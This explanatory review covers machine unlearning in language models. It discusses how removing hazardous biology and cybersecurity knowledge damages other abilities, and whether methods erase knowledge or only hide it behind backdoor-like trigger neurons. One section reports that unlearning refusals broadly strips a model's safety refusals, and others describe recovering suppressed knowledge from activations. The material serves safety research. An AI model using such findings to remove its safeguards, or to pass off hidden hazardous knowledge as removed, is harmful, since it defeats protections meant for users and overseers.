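*Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is hard to remove social biases without harming reasoning. Its more selective method improved reasoning scores by 62.6% over existing methods. A gap that large suggests the existing methods seriously harmed reasoning, but measuring the harm would require comparing their scores with the original model's.

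Some recent results look much better. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested a variant of NPO on a three-billion-parameter Llama unlearning TOFU, with and without an extra term that reshapes the model's activations. With the extra term, scores rose from 64.4% to 65.4% on school mathematics and from 43.9% to 44.9% on a test of truthfulness. The largest fall was on a coding test, from 45.1% to 41.5%.

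That fall is six problems out of 164, well within what chance could produce. A test this small could also easily miss a real loss of five points. Both versions had already undergone unlearning, so the comparison shows that the extra term did little harm, but not how much harm the NPO variant did.

### Removing rarely used weights

Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire removed the parts that a network seems to use for few texts, without choosing any subject to remove, and then checked which abilities had got worse.

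They found these parts by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. A memorized passage has high curvature in a few directions of its own, because small changes there make the model forget the exact words. If 10,000 passages each have a curvature of 100 in a private direction and 1 in a direction they all share, the average curvature is 0.01 in each private direction and 1 in the shared one. Directions with low average curvature are therefore good candidates for memorized text.

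Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from the activations entering each weight matrix and the gradients at its output, using about 20 million tokens. They split each matrix into components, kept the highest-curvature ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, editing two of the three matrices that carry signals into or out of each layer's neurons.

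| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Science questions with a relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Logic with true and false statements | 76.4% | 81.2% |

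On trivia questions, the model lost 13 points when it had to remember the answers but only 4 when it could read them in an article. It kept most of its ability to understand a question and find the answer, so the damage was mainly to stored facts. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original on the heads of companies but barely changed on the largest cities of countries.

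Removing the facts also made the model worse at arithmetic. In one problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, while its score on university-level computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized sums the way it memorizes facts, or that it may use a real addition procedure that depends on precise, rarely used directions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an edit aimed at rarely used weights can damage a skill that most people would call reasoning.

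The gain in logic, 12 questions out of 250, is less convincing than the losses. In Merullo and colleagues' example of improved reasoning, the edited model reaches the right answer but wrongly simplifies "False or not True" to "True" on the way.

The results suggest that a network stores facts and some kinds of reasoning separately enough for an edit to affect one much more than the other. But the edit removed rare knowledge from every subject, so the results don't show that a developer can remove hazardous biology and keep the rest of biology. On a harder version of MMLU, the edit lowered the model's scores by 2.5 points in biology and 7.6 in mathematics.

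Which skills the model keeps also depends on the method. Balanced Subnet, the method that made the model repeat "measure", lowered the mathematics score by only 6.5 points and barely affected trivia. But it lowered the score on a test of adjective order by 18 points, compared with 4 for the curvature edit.

### Changes in behaviour

Unlearning can also change which requests a model refuses. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, applied NPO to refusals instead of facts. They wanted a model to answer requests in one area, such as cybersecurity, while still refusing requests in others. They ran two experiments on Mistral-7B. The forget set was about 600 refusals of cybersecurity requests in one, and a similar number of refusals from a broad category they call "safety" in the other.

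| Share of test requests refused | Original | After unlearning cybersecurity refusals | After unlearning safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% |
| Toxicity | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals mainly affected safety refusals as well. Unlearning safety refusals had much wider effects, and left the model refusing fewer cybersecurity requests than safety ones. Some of this is unsurprising, since many cybersecurity requests are also unsafe in the ordinary sense. The fall in refusals in the bias category is harder to explain that way, because its test questions are about religious stereotypes.

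A second model, Qwen-7B, showed a similar pattern. After it unlearned safety refusals, its refusal rate fell from 93% to 13% in cybersecurity and from 100% to 62% in bias.

MMLU scores fell by about 1 point or less in all four experiments, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues selected versions of the models that had lost little on MMLU. A developer who selected models the same way and ran no other tests would have missed the change in behaviour.

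Ordinary training on examples of compliance, which the researchers ran for comparison, also reduced refusals in other areas, so the spillover isn't specific to unlearning. Adding refusals from those areas to the retain set helped only partly. Mistral's refusals recovered completely in cybersecurity but only to 56.5% in bias.

The forget set in these experiments consisted of refusals, so the results don't predict what would happen if a developer removed facts about viruses. Suresh and Hariharan provide more direct evidence. They used AlphaEdit to edit only facts, and the models still became worse at refusing unsafe requests, although this was after thousands of edits.

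## Does a small side effect mean the knowledge was only hidden?

A method can avoid side effects entirely if it leaves the knowledge in place. The classifier that Liu and colleagues tested, which scrambles questions on a chosen subject before the model processes them, did no harm in neighbouring subjects and left every fact in the weights. A method that changes the weights could do much the same thing if the model learns to garble its own processing whenever hazardous material comes up. The model's WMDP score would then fall to the level of guessing, while its MMLU score would barely change.

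Li and colleagues found that RMU lowered WMDP scores and kept general abilities, which they took as a sign that unlearning might be a concrete way to reduce misuse. But neither test shows whether the hazardous knowledge is gone, so we can't infer from these scores that a network stores it separately enough to cut it out.

In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap looked for hazardous knowledge inside models that other groups had altered and published. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

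### Two ways to mark the same exam

The study covered 23 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, that had undergone unlearning to remove cybersecurity knowledge. Infobae reports that their accuracy on the 1,987 WMDP cybersecurity questions had dropped towards chance, while their general performance held up. Some scored close to 25%, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

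Those scores come from the usual procedure, in which the model picks a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. The table uses an invented question to show how the two measures can disagree. Each column gives the model's relative preference among the options.

| Option | Letter, before | Letter, after | Text, before | Text, after |
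|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 70% | 24% | 80% | 50% |
| First wrong answer | 10% | 27% | 10% | 22% |
| Second wrong answer | 10% | 25% | 6% | 16% |
| Third wrong answer | 10% | 24% | 4% | 12% |

After unlearning, this model chooses the wrong letter but still prefers the text of the right answer by more than two to one. Choosing a letter takes an extra step, because the model has to compare the options and match the best one to its label. Damage to that step lowers the score even if the fact is intact.

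In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the text of the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

"Most" is a stricter threshold than it sounds, because the original model guessed some of its right answers. In tests by Li and colleagues, Zephyr-7B scored 44% on these questions before unlearning. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest with 25% accuracy, it knew about 25 in every 100 and guessed another 19 correctly. An altered version that had lost all of this knowledge would still rank the right answer first on about 11 of those 44 questions by chance. To reach 22, half of the 44, it would need to have kept about 15 of the 25 facts.

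That calculation ignores cues in the wording, which can help a model with no relevant knowledge. In many of the questions a model originally got right, the right answer will sound more plausible than the others, and it may still do so after the model has lost the facts. Testing a model never trained on the cybersecurity text would show how much of the result comes from such cues. Without that comparison, the finding is strong for checkpoints far above the halfway mark and weaker for any just above it.

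The other nine checkpoints may not have lost the knowledge either, since enough disruption would also spoil the ranking of the texts. The 23 checkpoints are not independent results, because they come from a smaller number of families of methods. Infobae reports that the study didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

### Neurons that fire on cybersecurity text

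According to Infobae's description of the findings, the methods that score best on the standard test behave like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text but stay weak on other text. If a neuron normally adds a vector 1% as long as the model's running total, firing 50 times more strongly makes that vector half as long as the total, which badly distorts the input to later layers.

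Dang and colleagues had already compared unlearned models to backdoored ones, and the neurons Shone and Dunlap describe suggest how the trigger works inside the model. RMU would probably produce a similar trigger, since it trains a model to have large activations only on forget text.

This mechanism explains the small side effects. Few MMLU questions resemble cybersecurity text, so the neurons stay inactive on most of the test and the average score hardly changes. It also explains the large losses in subjects close to the target, such as the 38 points that Yi-34B lost in computer security under RMU. A question about defending a network uses many of the same words as a question about attacking one, so it probably activates the same neurons.

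If so, the 38-point loss measures how widely the trigger fires and is only weak evidence of how the model stores the two subjects. A trigger that responds to the vocabulary shared by attack and defence would block both, even if the model stored them in completely separate weights. Conversely, a very narrow trigger could block the hazardous questions and spare all of ordinary computer security, even if the two depended on exactly the same neurons.

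### Answers that form and then disappear

With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO), and TAR, the answer instead seems to form in the middle layers, and the later layers then suppress it. The damage affects both cybersecurity text and other text.

凤凰网 reports that in these models, a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger with TAR. This helps to explain the wider damage, because strengthening neurons that are active on every text interferes with how the model processes a recipe as well as a question about malware.

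Such broad suppression can leave the order of the answers unchanged. Suppose a model gives the text of the right answer a probability of 2% and that of the best wrong answer 0.1%, and unlearning then makes all technical language 400 times less likely. The probabilities fall to 0.005% and 0.00025%. The model will almost never write the right answer, but that answer is still twenty times as likely as the wrong one.

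These methods therefore have heavy side effects, even though the knowledge seems to have survived. The RippleBench results are consistent with this, since gradient difference and TAR did damage at every distance from hazardous biology. On this evidence, a developer who accepts such damage may still not get thorough removal.

### Evidence from other studies

Another way to test whether a model has lost a fact is to ask about it in a different language. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU's questions about invented authors into five languages and made models forget the facts in some languages but not others. How well the forgetting carried over to the other languages varied widely, and it did so best between languages that share a family or script. If the models had lost the facts themselves, the language of the question should have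 mattered much less.

Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning acted mainly in the later layers and left the early layers, where the languages share a representation, largely intact. This resembles the late suppression in Shone and Dunlap's second group. However, the models had learned these invented facts in a short extra round of training, and may have stored them less deeply than facts that appeared in thousands of documents.

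*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a mathematical argument for the same conclusion. It divides a model into a backbone, which computes the hidden activations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Any information about a fact in the output has to come through the activations, so erasing the fact there would also erase it from the output. But removing a fact from the output doesn't necessarily erase it from the activations, because the decoder can discard information it receives. The paper derives an upper limit on how much the output reveals, which can be very small, and a lower limit on how much the activations contain, which depends only on the backbone and stays above zero whatever the decoder does. This proves that knowledge can be hidden, but not that a particular unlearning method merely hides it, because most methods also change the backbone, and RMU changes only the backbone.

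*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about two of the main methods, RMU and NPO, and classes both as erasure. It describes a tool that reads a model's answer from its activations, even when the model outputs something else. The tool works on models that withhold knowledge, but after RMU or NPO its reading falls to the same level as for questions whose answers the model never learned.

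Part of the disagreement is about what "erased" means. The paper counts knowledge as erased if nobody can get it out of the model as it stands, and accepts that the knowledge may still be recoverable by other means. A model whose activations become noise on the target subject would meet that definition while keeping the facts in its weights, which could explain the RMU result. The NPO result is harder to reconcile with Shone and Dunlap's, since they report that the answer does appear in the middle layers. The two groups may have applied NPO at different strengths or looked at different layers.

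Other studies have often found that supposedly removed knowledge can be recovered, and the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls true forgetting in large models an open challenge.

### Would real removal score worse?

Shone and Dunlap suggest that a method that truly erases hazardous knowledge might score badly on current tests, because that knowledge may be tied to other topics inside the model. Erasing it would then lower MMLU scores, while a backdoor would not. Researchers who publish the checkpoint with the best pair of scores would tend to publish the backdoor, so the good scores of existing methods would partly result from how the methods are tested.

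The strongest support comes from the first part of their work, on ordinary facts. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, removal required changing between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网. When they interfered with the neurons for who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model replaced García Márquez with Borges, another celebrated Latin American writer. It had lost the name but kept the related concepts. The cybersecurity checkpoints mostly didn't do this, since 14 of them still ranked the right answer first.

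A whole subject would be harder to remove, as a rough calculation shows. If a model knows 500 of the 1,987 answers and each depends on 100 neurons that nothing else uses, removing all 500 would disable 50,000 neurons, more than a tenth of the roughly 460,000 in one of these models. If the answers share neurons, far fewer would need to be disabled, but the shared neurons would probably represent general ideas such as networks and passwords, which the model also uses to answer harmless computing questions.

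*SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, also states that true removal often means changing all of a model's weights and may harm its usefulness. It classes gradient ascent among the methods intended to remove knowledge, so Shone and Dunlap's finding that gradient ascent suppresses answers is more striking. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some experimental support for the link between removal and harm. Unlearning in a model's late layers failed to erase knowledge across languages, and unlearning in its early layers ruined its ability to handle several languages. But the paper also claims that a method aimed at layers that don't depend on language achieves real removal, after training on three languages and testing on up to twelve. If that result holds up, the choice between hiding knowledge and harming the model is less stark than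 the suggestion implies.

None of this evidence tests the suggestion directly. A direct test would use a method known to remove cybersecurity knowledge, then measure what else the model lost. The finding that existing methods hide knowledge is weaker evidence, because hiding would probably be easier to learn than removal even if the knowledge were perfectly separable. Once a model produces the wrong answers or scrambled activations that the loss function rewards, erasing the knowledge as well would not lower the loss. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, notes in its account of the study that the results don't show that complete removal is impossible.

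The choice of forget set could also explain much of the pattern. The altered models learned to forget a collection of cybersecurity texts, but the exam covered the subject in general. Many of the same facts presumably appear in manuals, programming forums and news stories that were never in the forget set. According to Infobae, the researchers think a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that the forget set leaves out. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with songs and books. Forget sets built by searching for matching words often did little to stop a model from reciting a work, and the paper concludes that the choice of data determines both what a model can unlearn and what else gets worse.

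By the classical standard, a model that can still recall those facts may be behaving correctly, since a model never trained on the forget set would recall them too. A method that removed exactly what the model learned from the forget set would leave the WMDP score high and look like a failure. Real removal could therefore look bad because the MMLU score falls too far or because the WMDP score doesn't fall far enough, but only a fall in MMLU would suggest entanglement.

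### From cybersecurity to biology

Cybersecurity knowledge may be unusually hard to remove. Attackers and defenders use most of the same knowledge, as Li and colleagues pointed out, and people discuss it all over the public internet. Advanced virology is probably more concentrated in research papers, so a forget set of papers could cover a larger share of what a model knows about it. Real removal might therefore be easier in biology, and the proportion there could be lower than 14 in 23.

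The wording of the WMDP biology questions would also complicate a repeat of the experiment, because a model comparing answer texts could respond to cues such as an option's length. The reduced set of questions that O'Brien and colleagues used would work better.

Some results in biology already suggest that the knowledge was only hidden, though. Dang and colleagues set off their trigger with a virus name, and in RippleBench most altered models did much better on topics closely related to the WMDP questions than on the questions themselves. A backdoor may also be less suitable for biology than for cybersecurity, because doctors, vaccine researchers and students use the names of dangerous viruses every day, and a trigger that responds to those names would block their questions too.

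## Can a more selective edit avoid the damage?

Most unlearning methods put few limits on how training may change a model, so the result can be as crude as scrambling the model's handling of every text that mentions a virus. A developer could instead restrict the edit to the weights that store the unwanted knowledge. Alternatively, the developer could allow changes to any weight, but only along the directions in activation space that are specific to that knowledge.

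### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

To edit only the right weights, researchers first have to find them, usually with causal tracing, the method that guided the choice of layers for ROME. They run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then run it again with noise in the part of the input that names the tower, so that the model no longer answers "Paris". Then they copy activations from the normal run into the noisy one, one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings "Paris" back, that layer seems to hold the fact.

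In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that they could change a fact by editing a different layer from the one tracing had picked out, and that the tracing results did not show which layer would be best to edit. This may be because all the layers add their outputs to the same running total, so if one layer adds "Paris", an edit to a later layer can subtract it.

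That result doesn't establish whether editing the place where a fact is stored does less harm to other facts than editing elsewhere, only whether the edit works. To test this, researchers need a model in which they know for certain where the fact is stored.

### Storing facts in a known place

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) chose which neurons would hold the knowledge to be removed. They started with the TOFU questions about invented authors and trained a model on the 90% it should keep, updating all its weights. Then they picked a tenth of the model's neurons at random and taught it the remaining questions by changing only what those neurons add to the running total, so whatever it learned from those questions had to be in those neurons.

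They then made the model forget the same questions by editing either only the neurons that stored them or only a different random tenth of the neurons. The table gives the results for a Llama model with eight billion weights. The score is the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, so a perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Editing the storing neurons | Editing other neurons |
|---|---|---|
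| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 |
| Training to prefer "I don't know" | 0.492 | 0.497 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 |

Three of the four methods worked slightly better when applied in the wrong place, but all the differences are small enough to be chance. The results were similar with a second model and a second measure. Lee and colleagues also tested three published techniques for finding the right neurons, and on both models, choosing neurons at random gave a better trade-off than any of them.

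The experiment's design suggests why location didn't help. The neurons that stored the forgotten authors were already in use for grammar and for the authors the model should keep, so editing them was about as risky as editing any others. The two sets of neurons could also produce much the same outputs, because each had roughly 1,400 neurons in every layer. When Lee and colleagues trained each set to reproduce the layer outputs of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, both came about equally close.

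The experiment could have missed a small benefit. It also forced the facts into place during a short extra round of training, and a model may store facts differently when it learns them in its main training.

### Choosing among whole layers

Neurons scattered at random may be interchangeable, but whole layers are less so because they do different jobs. When a model is asked which sport an athlete plays, some layers look up the sport and add it to the activations for the athlete's name. Later parts of the network turn this information into an answer.

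In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for the lookup layers in three models with seven to nine billion weights. They trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then trained the models to give a wrong sport for some athletes, changing only those layers. For comparison, they also edited equally large parts chosen by causal tracing or at random, as well as the whole model.

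Editing the lookup layers made the change more thorough. When Guo and colleagues turned the prompts into multiple-choice questions, models edited in those layers gave the new answer more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40%. The benefit for side effects was smaller. In a separate test on assorted facts from CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers affected similar facts slightly less often than edits elsewhere.

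Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, also found that where an edit is made affects how thoroughly it removes knowledge. They checked which words each list of weights makes more likely, and used this to identify lists that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these lists, but deleting them removed the associated knowledge.

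The best evidence that restricting an edit to selected layers reduces side effects comes from models that handle images as well as text. *Where Identity Lives*, a 2026 paper on making such models forget people's identities, ranked layers by causal tracing and applied NPO to the top ones. It reports that this improved both forgetting and retention compared with an unrestricted edit. When the edit targeted middle-ranked layers, the model forgot too little. When it targeted random or bottom-ranked layers, the model forgot identities only as its other knowledge collapsed.

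Even there, tracing alone would have misled the researchers, because it also gave a strong signal for the attention components, which move information between tokens. Editing those components barely reduced the model's knowledge of the people. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) therefore treats evidence about where knowledge is stored as one factor in choosing which weights to edit, and considers whether that choice should change during unlearning.

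### When the forget and retain sets have separate weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, separated the knowledge more strictly than Lee and colleagues had. They trained open models with one and seven billion weights on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text updated all of them. When each group had only 1% or 2%, the models didn't reliably memorize the details. They used three groups as the forget set and the other three as the retain set.

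The researchers could then measure a method's precision as the probability that a random weight assigned to the forget set shows more sign of editing than a random weight outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. They tested three existing methods. SimNPO and AlphaEdit appeared in earlier experiments, and MemFlex edits only the parts of the network where the forget and retain gradients differ. They also gave gradient difference an unfair advantage by confining it to the forget set's weights. The table averages four tests on the larger model, one for each kind of personal detail.

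| | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Gradient difference, confined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the edit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Forget answers: tokens still right | 32% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Retain answers: tokens still right | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Retain answers: average probability | 1% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Change in MMLU (points) | +0.2 | 0.0 | −27.9 | −0.6 |

In RippleBench, gradient difference damaged performance at every distance from hazardous biology, but here it lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that unlearning becomes much easier once a developer knows where the knowledge is.

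The table doesn't fully support that conclusion. MemFlex made the model forget just as much and lowered its MMLU score no more, although it found the right weights no more often than chance. It did, however, make the model much less sure of the answers it should have kept. Confining an edit may therefore protect general knowledge even when the edit is in the wrong place. Testing this would require confining gradient difference to a random set of weights of the same size, which the LACUNA experiment didn't do. Lee and colleagues made that kind of comparison and found no benefit from editing the right location.

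The two experiments also differ in where the knowledge to keep was stored. In LACUNA, it had separate weights from the details to forget. In the earlier experiment, it was spread over the whole network, including the neurons that stored the forgotten authors. A normally trained model is probably closer to the one in the earlier experiment, since papers on dangerous viruses and lectures on vaccines update the same weights.

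LACUNA also doesn't test whether a method can remove some details while keeping others of the same kind. Some methods did poorly when the forget and retain sets contained the same kind of detail, so Boglioni and colleagues always used different kinds, such as email addresses to forget and phone numbers to keep. That makes the task easier than removing one part of virology and keeping another.

### Suppressing biology features

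When harmless knowledge uses the same weights as the knowledge being removed, choosing which weights to edit can't protect it. Editing along the right direction sometimes can, as in the earlier example of two concepts stored in two neurons, but the right directions are hard to find in a real network.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that looks for them. Its first half converts a model's activations at each token into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the activations from the few that remain:

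activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature and d₁ is its direction. Training rewards reconstructing the original vector accurately with few active features, and many of the resulting features respond to a recognizable topic.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used this technique on two Gemma models with about two billion weights each. They discarded features that were active on more than about 1% of Wikipedia text and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the WMDP biology papers. Whenever a chosen feature became active, they replaced its strength with a fixed negative number. Replacing a strength of 2 with −20, for example, adds −22 times the feature's direction to the activations.

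One feature responded to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. Farrell and colleagues tested it on a WMDP question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, but setting it to around −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with more than 99% confidence. The model's loss on ordinary web text hardly rose.

Evolution and mutation are ordinary biology, so the edit is less precise than it looks. A model that can't use these concepts properly would probably struggle with a school biology exam. The side-effect tests couldn't have shown this because they covered only US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, plus the loss on web text.

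Removing more of the subject required suppressing several features at once, and suppressing 10 worked better than suppressing 20 or 50. At a similar level of forgetting, the altered model's scores on the four exam subjects fell more than those of a model altered with RMU, though its loss on web text rose less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the technique would have to improve to compete with RMU. The technique also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still has the knowledge.

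They tested whether the features' directions mattered by using each chosen feature only to detect when to intervene, then pushing the activations along a random feature's direction instead. In one model, forgetting worked much less well. In the other, random directions worked just as well, so the features seem to have acted mainly as triggers for disruption, like the backdoors Shone and Dunlap later described.

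In the same comparison, one Gemma model altered with RMU answered "A" to 62% of questions, up from 25% before the edit. Some of the measured loss of biology knowledge could therefore come from a change in how the model picks answer letters, especially on RippleBench, where "A" is rarely correct.

### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

A later method tries to identify what harmful and harmless knowledge share and leave it unchanged. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) first computed the weight update that would make a one-billion-weight Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris. This update overlapped by 84% with the one for forgetting that the capital of Spain is Madrid. If the two gradients were equally long, a small training step to forget the Paris fact would raise the loss on the Madrid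 fact 84% as fast as the loss on the Paris fact. The overlap with the update for forgetting an unrelated fact, that salt contains sodium, was 10%.

Such an update therefore also affects how the model handles capitals, countries and sentences of that form, and most of what it changes is not specific to France.

Each weight update is the product of a list of activations and an error signal, and CIR cleans both lists before multiplying them:

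1. It runs the model on the forget texts and records the activations and error signals in each layer's neurons.
2. It finds what these lists have in common. This means their average, and then their principal components, which are the directions along which they vary most.
3. It removes those common directions from each list. If a is a list of activations and m is the average, scaled to length 1, the first subtraction is a′ = a − (a · m)m. The next subtractions do the same for 24 principal components of the activations, and for 36 of the error signals.
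4. It multiplies the two cleaned lists and uses the result to update the weights.

After each pass through the forget texts, it computes the common directions again, because they drift as the model changes.

As a simplified example, suppose the activations have three entries, standing for "a question about a capital", "France" and "Spain". The French question gives (0.9, 0.44, 0) and the Spanish one gives (0.9, 0, 0.44), so they overlap by 0.81. Removing the shared first direction leaves (0, 0.44, 0) and (0, 0, 0.44), which don't overlap. An update built from the first of these would not change the answer about Spain.

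Sondej and Yang compared this approach with choosing individual weights. They made the model forget Paris again and used the effect on a similar fact about Rome to predict which changes would harm Madrid. When they blocked the riskiest weights one by one, the harm to Madrid was still 33% of the intended effect. Blocking whole rows and columns of the matrix, which amounts to removing entries from the activations and error signals, cut this to 5%. They chose to remove directions instead of entries because superposition means that one entry helps represent several concepts.

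CIR can use various forget terms. The version tested on hazardous knowledge pushes the output of neurons in some early and middle layers until it is at right angles to its original direction. It also trains on a retain set. For biology, this was general web text about biology, which is closer to the hazardous knowledge than the Wikipedia text RMU uses.

### What "30 times less disruption" means

Sondej and Yang used CIR on Llama-3.1-8B to remove the facts behind 112 WMDP biology questions and, separately, 165 cybersecurity questions. They report that CIR disrupted general performance 30 times less than the best older method, Circuit Breakers (the representation rerouting method in RippleBench). They measured disruption as the rise in the model's loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

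The factor of 30 comes from limits the researchers set. They stopped CIR once the loss rose by 0.1% and the older methods once it rose by 3%. They first tried the 0.1% limit on every method, but under it no older method lowered accuracy by more than 1 point. Even with the looser limit, the older methods removed less than CIR did.

The researchers measured accuracy after trying to restore the knowledge, so the scores reflect both how durable and how precise the forgetting is. An older method may have looked better before that attempt. All the methods used the same short forget sentences, which the researchers wrote to contain as little harmless material as possible, so better forget data can't explain CIR's advantage.

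In 50 runs on cybersecurity, using several variants of CIR, forgetting that happened before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% tended to last, while forgetting after that point was usually reversible. This is evidence against Shone and Dunlap's suggestion that truly removing knowledge might do more damage than hiding it, at least for a couple of hundred separate facts. Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe would require removing orders of magnitude more facts, and small amounts of damage could add up.

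### Would ordinary biology survive?

Like an MMLU average, a 0.1% rise in WikiText loss could hide damage in one subject. If virology passages made up 1% of the words, a 10% rise in loss on them would raise the overall loss by only about 0.1%. Sondej and Yang report no scores on ordinary biology exams, so their figures show that CIR spares general text but don't show whether it spares medical knowledge.

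In LACUNA, the larger model's MMLU score didn't fall after AlphaEdit, but the model got only 56% of the tokens right in the personal details it should have kept. Boglioni and colleagues found that AlphaEdit couldn't separate forget questions from retain questions in the same format because their activations overlapped too much. AlphaEdit, like CIR, relies on keeping its edits out of certain directions.

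CIR should protect much of what an introductory biology course covers. It finds the common directions in the forget texts themselves and removes them from the update. In texts about dangerous viruses, those directions should include general ideas such as infection and genes. The protection should be weakest for harmless facts about the same viruses. A particular virus may appear in only a few of the forget sentences, so its direction may not be among the 24 that CIR removes, and the update could still damage what the model knows about the vaccine against it.

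Comparing ripple curves for CIR and RMU at equal levels of forgetting would test whether CIR's advantage holds only for general text. If it does, CIR's curve would be well below RMU's far from the target but close to RMU's for the nearest topics.

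## Can the knowledge be kept out or kept separate during training?

CIR and the other selective edits try to separate knowledge that training has already mixed together. Developers can act earlier by filtering hazardous text out of the training data. Or they can control which weights learn from that text, so that the knowledge collects in a part of the network that is easy to delete. Filtering also gives the best available estimate of the unavoidable loss, which is the damage that no removal method could prevent.

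### Leaving out whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter for hazardous biology in two stages. They used a Llama model to extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set, then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into training. In the second stage, they used a small classifier to choose which of the remaining documents to discard. The whole filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

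Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens and a final phase of 50 billion, with extra scientific and instructional text. The strong filter discarded every document the keywords flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the main data and 9.4% of the final data. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it discarded 5.0% of the data. The classifier therefore labelled nearly half of the documents flagged in the final phase as harmless.

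Although the filter discarded a good deal of harmless science, the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, and filtering suppressed hazardous biology about as well as the unlearning methods they compared it with. Losing that science seems to do little harm to a model's performance in other subjects, but the result is weaker evidence about ordinary biology. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got about 50% of the WMDP biology questions right. A stronger model might have made more use of the discarded papers when answering questions on other subjects.

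The filtered models could still use biological information supplied in the prompt. This limits filtering as a safeguard, but it also suggests that filtering kept facts out of the models without removing their ability to reason about them.

### Leaving out single words

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. One article they labelled describes a water-efficient way to grow vegetables and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can drop the few medical words and keep the rest.

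They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the related subject to keep, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. They labelled the tokens with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Farrell and colleagues had used to edit a finished model. They picked out 600 features that respond to medical text and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated at least one, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Running the autoencoder on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to predict its labels.

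In one version of training, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model did not learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a blank marker replaced them.

Rathi and Radford compared token filters with document filters by training 521-million-parameter models with filters that dropped between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical papers, models trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than those trained with document filtering. In their largest models, both kinds of filter reduced scores on two medical exams to about the level of guessing. Token filtering lowered scores slightly in biology and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

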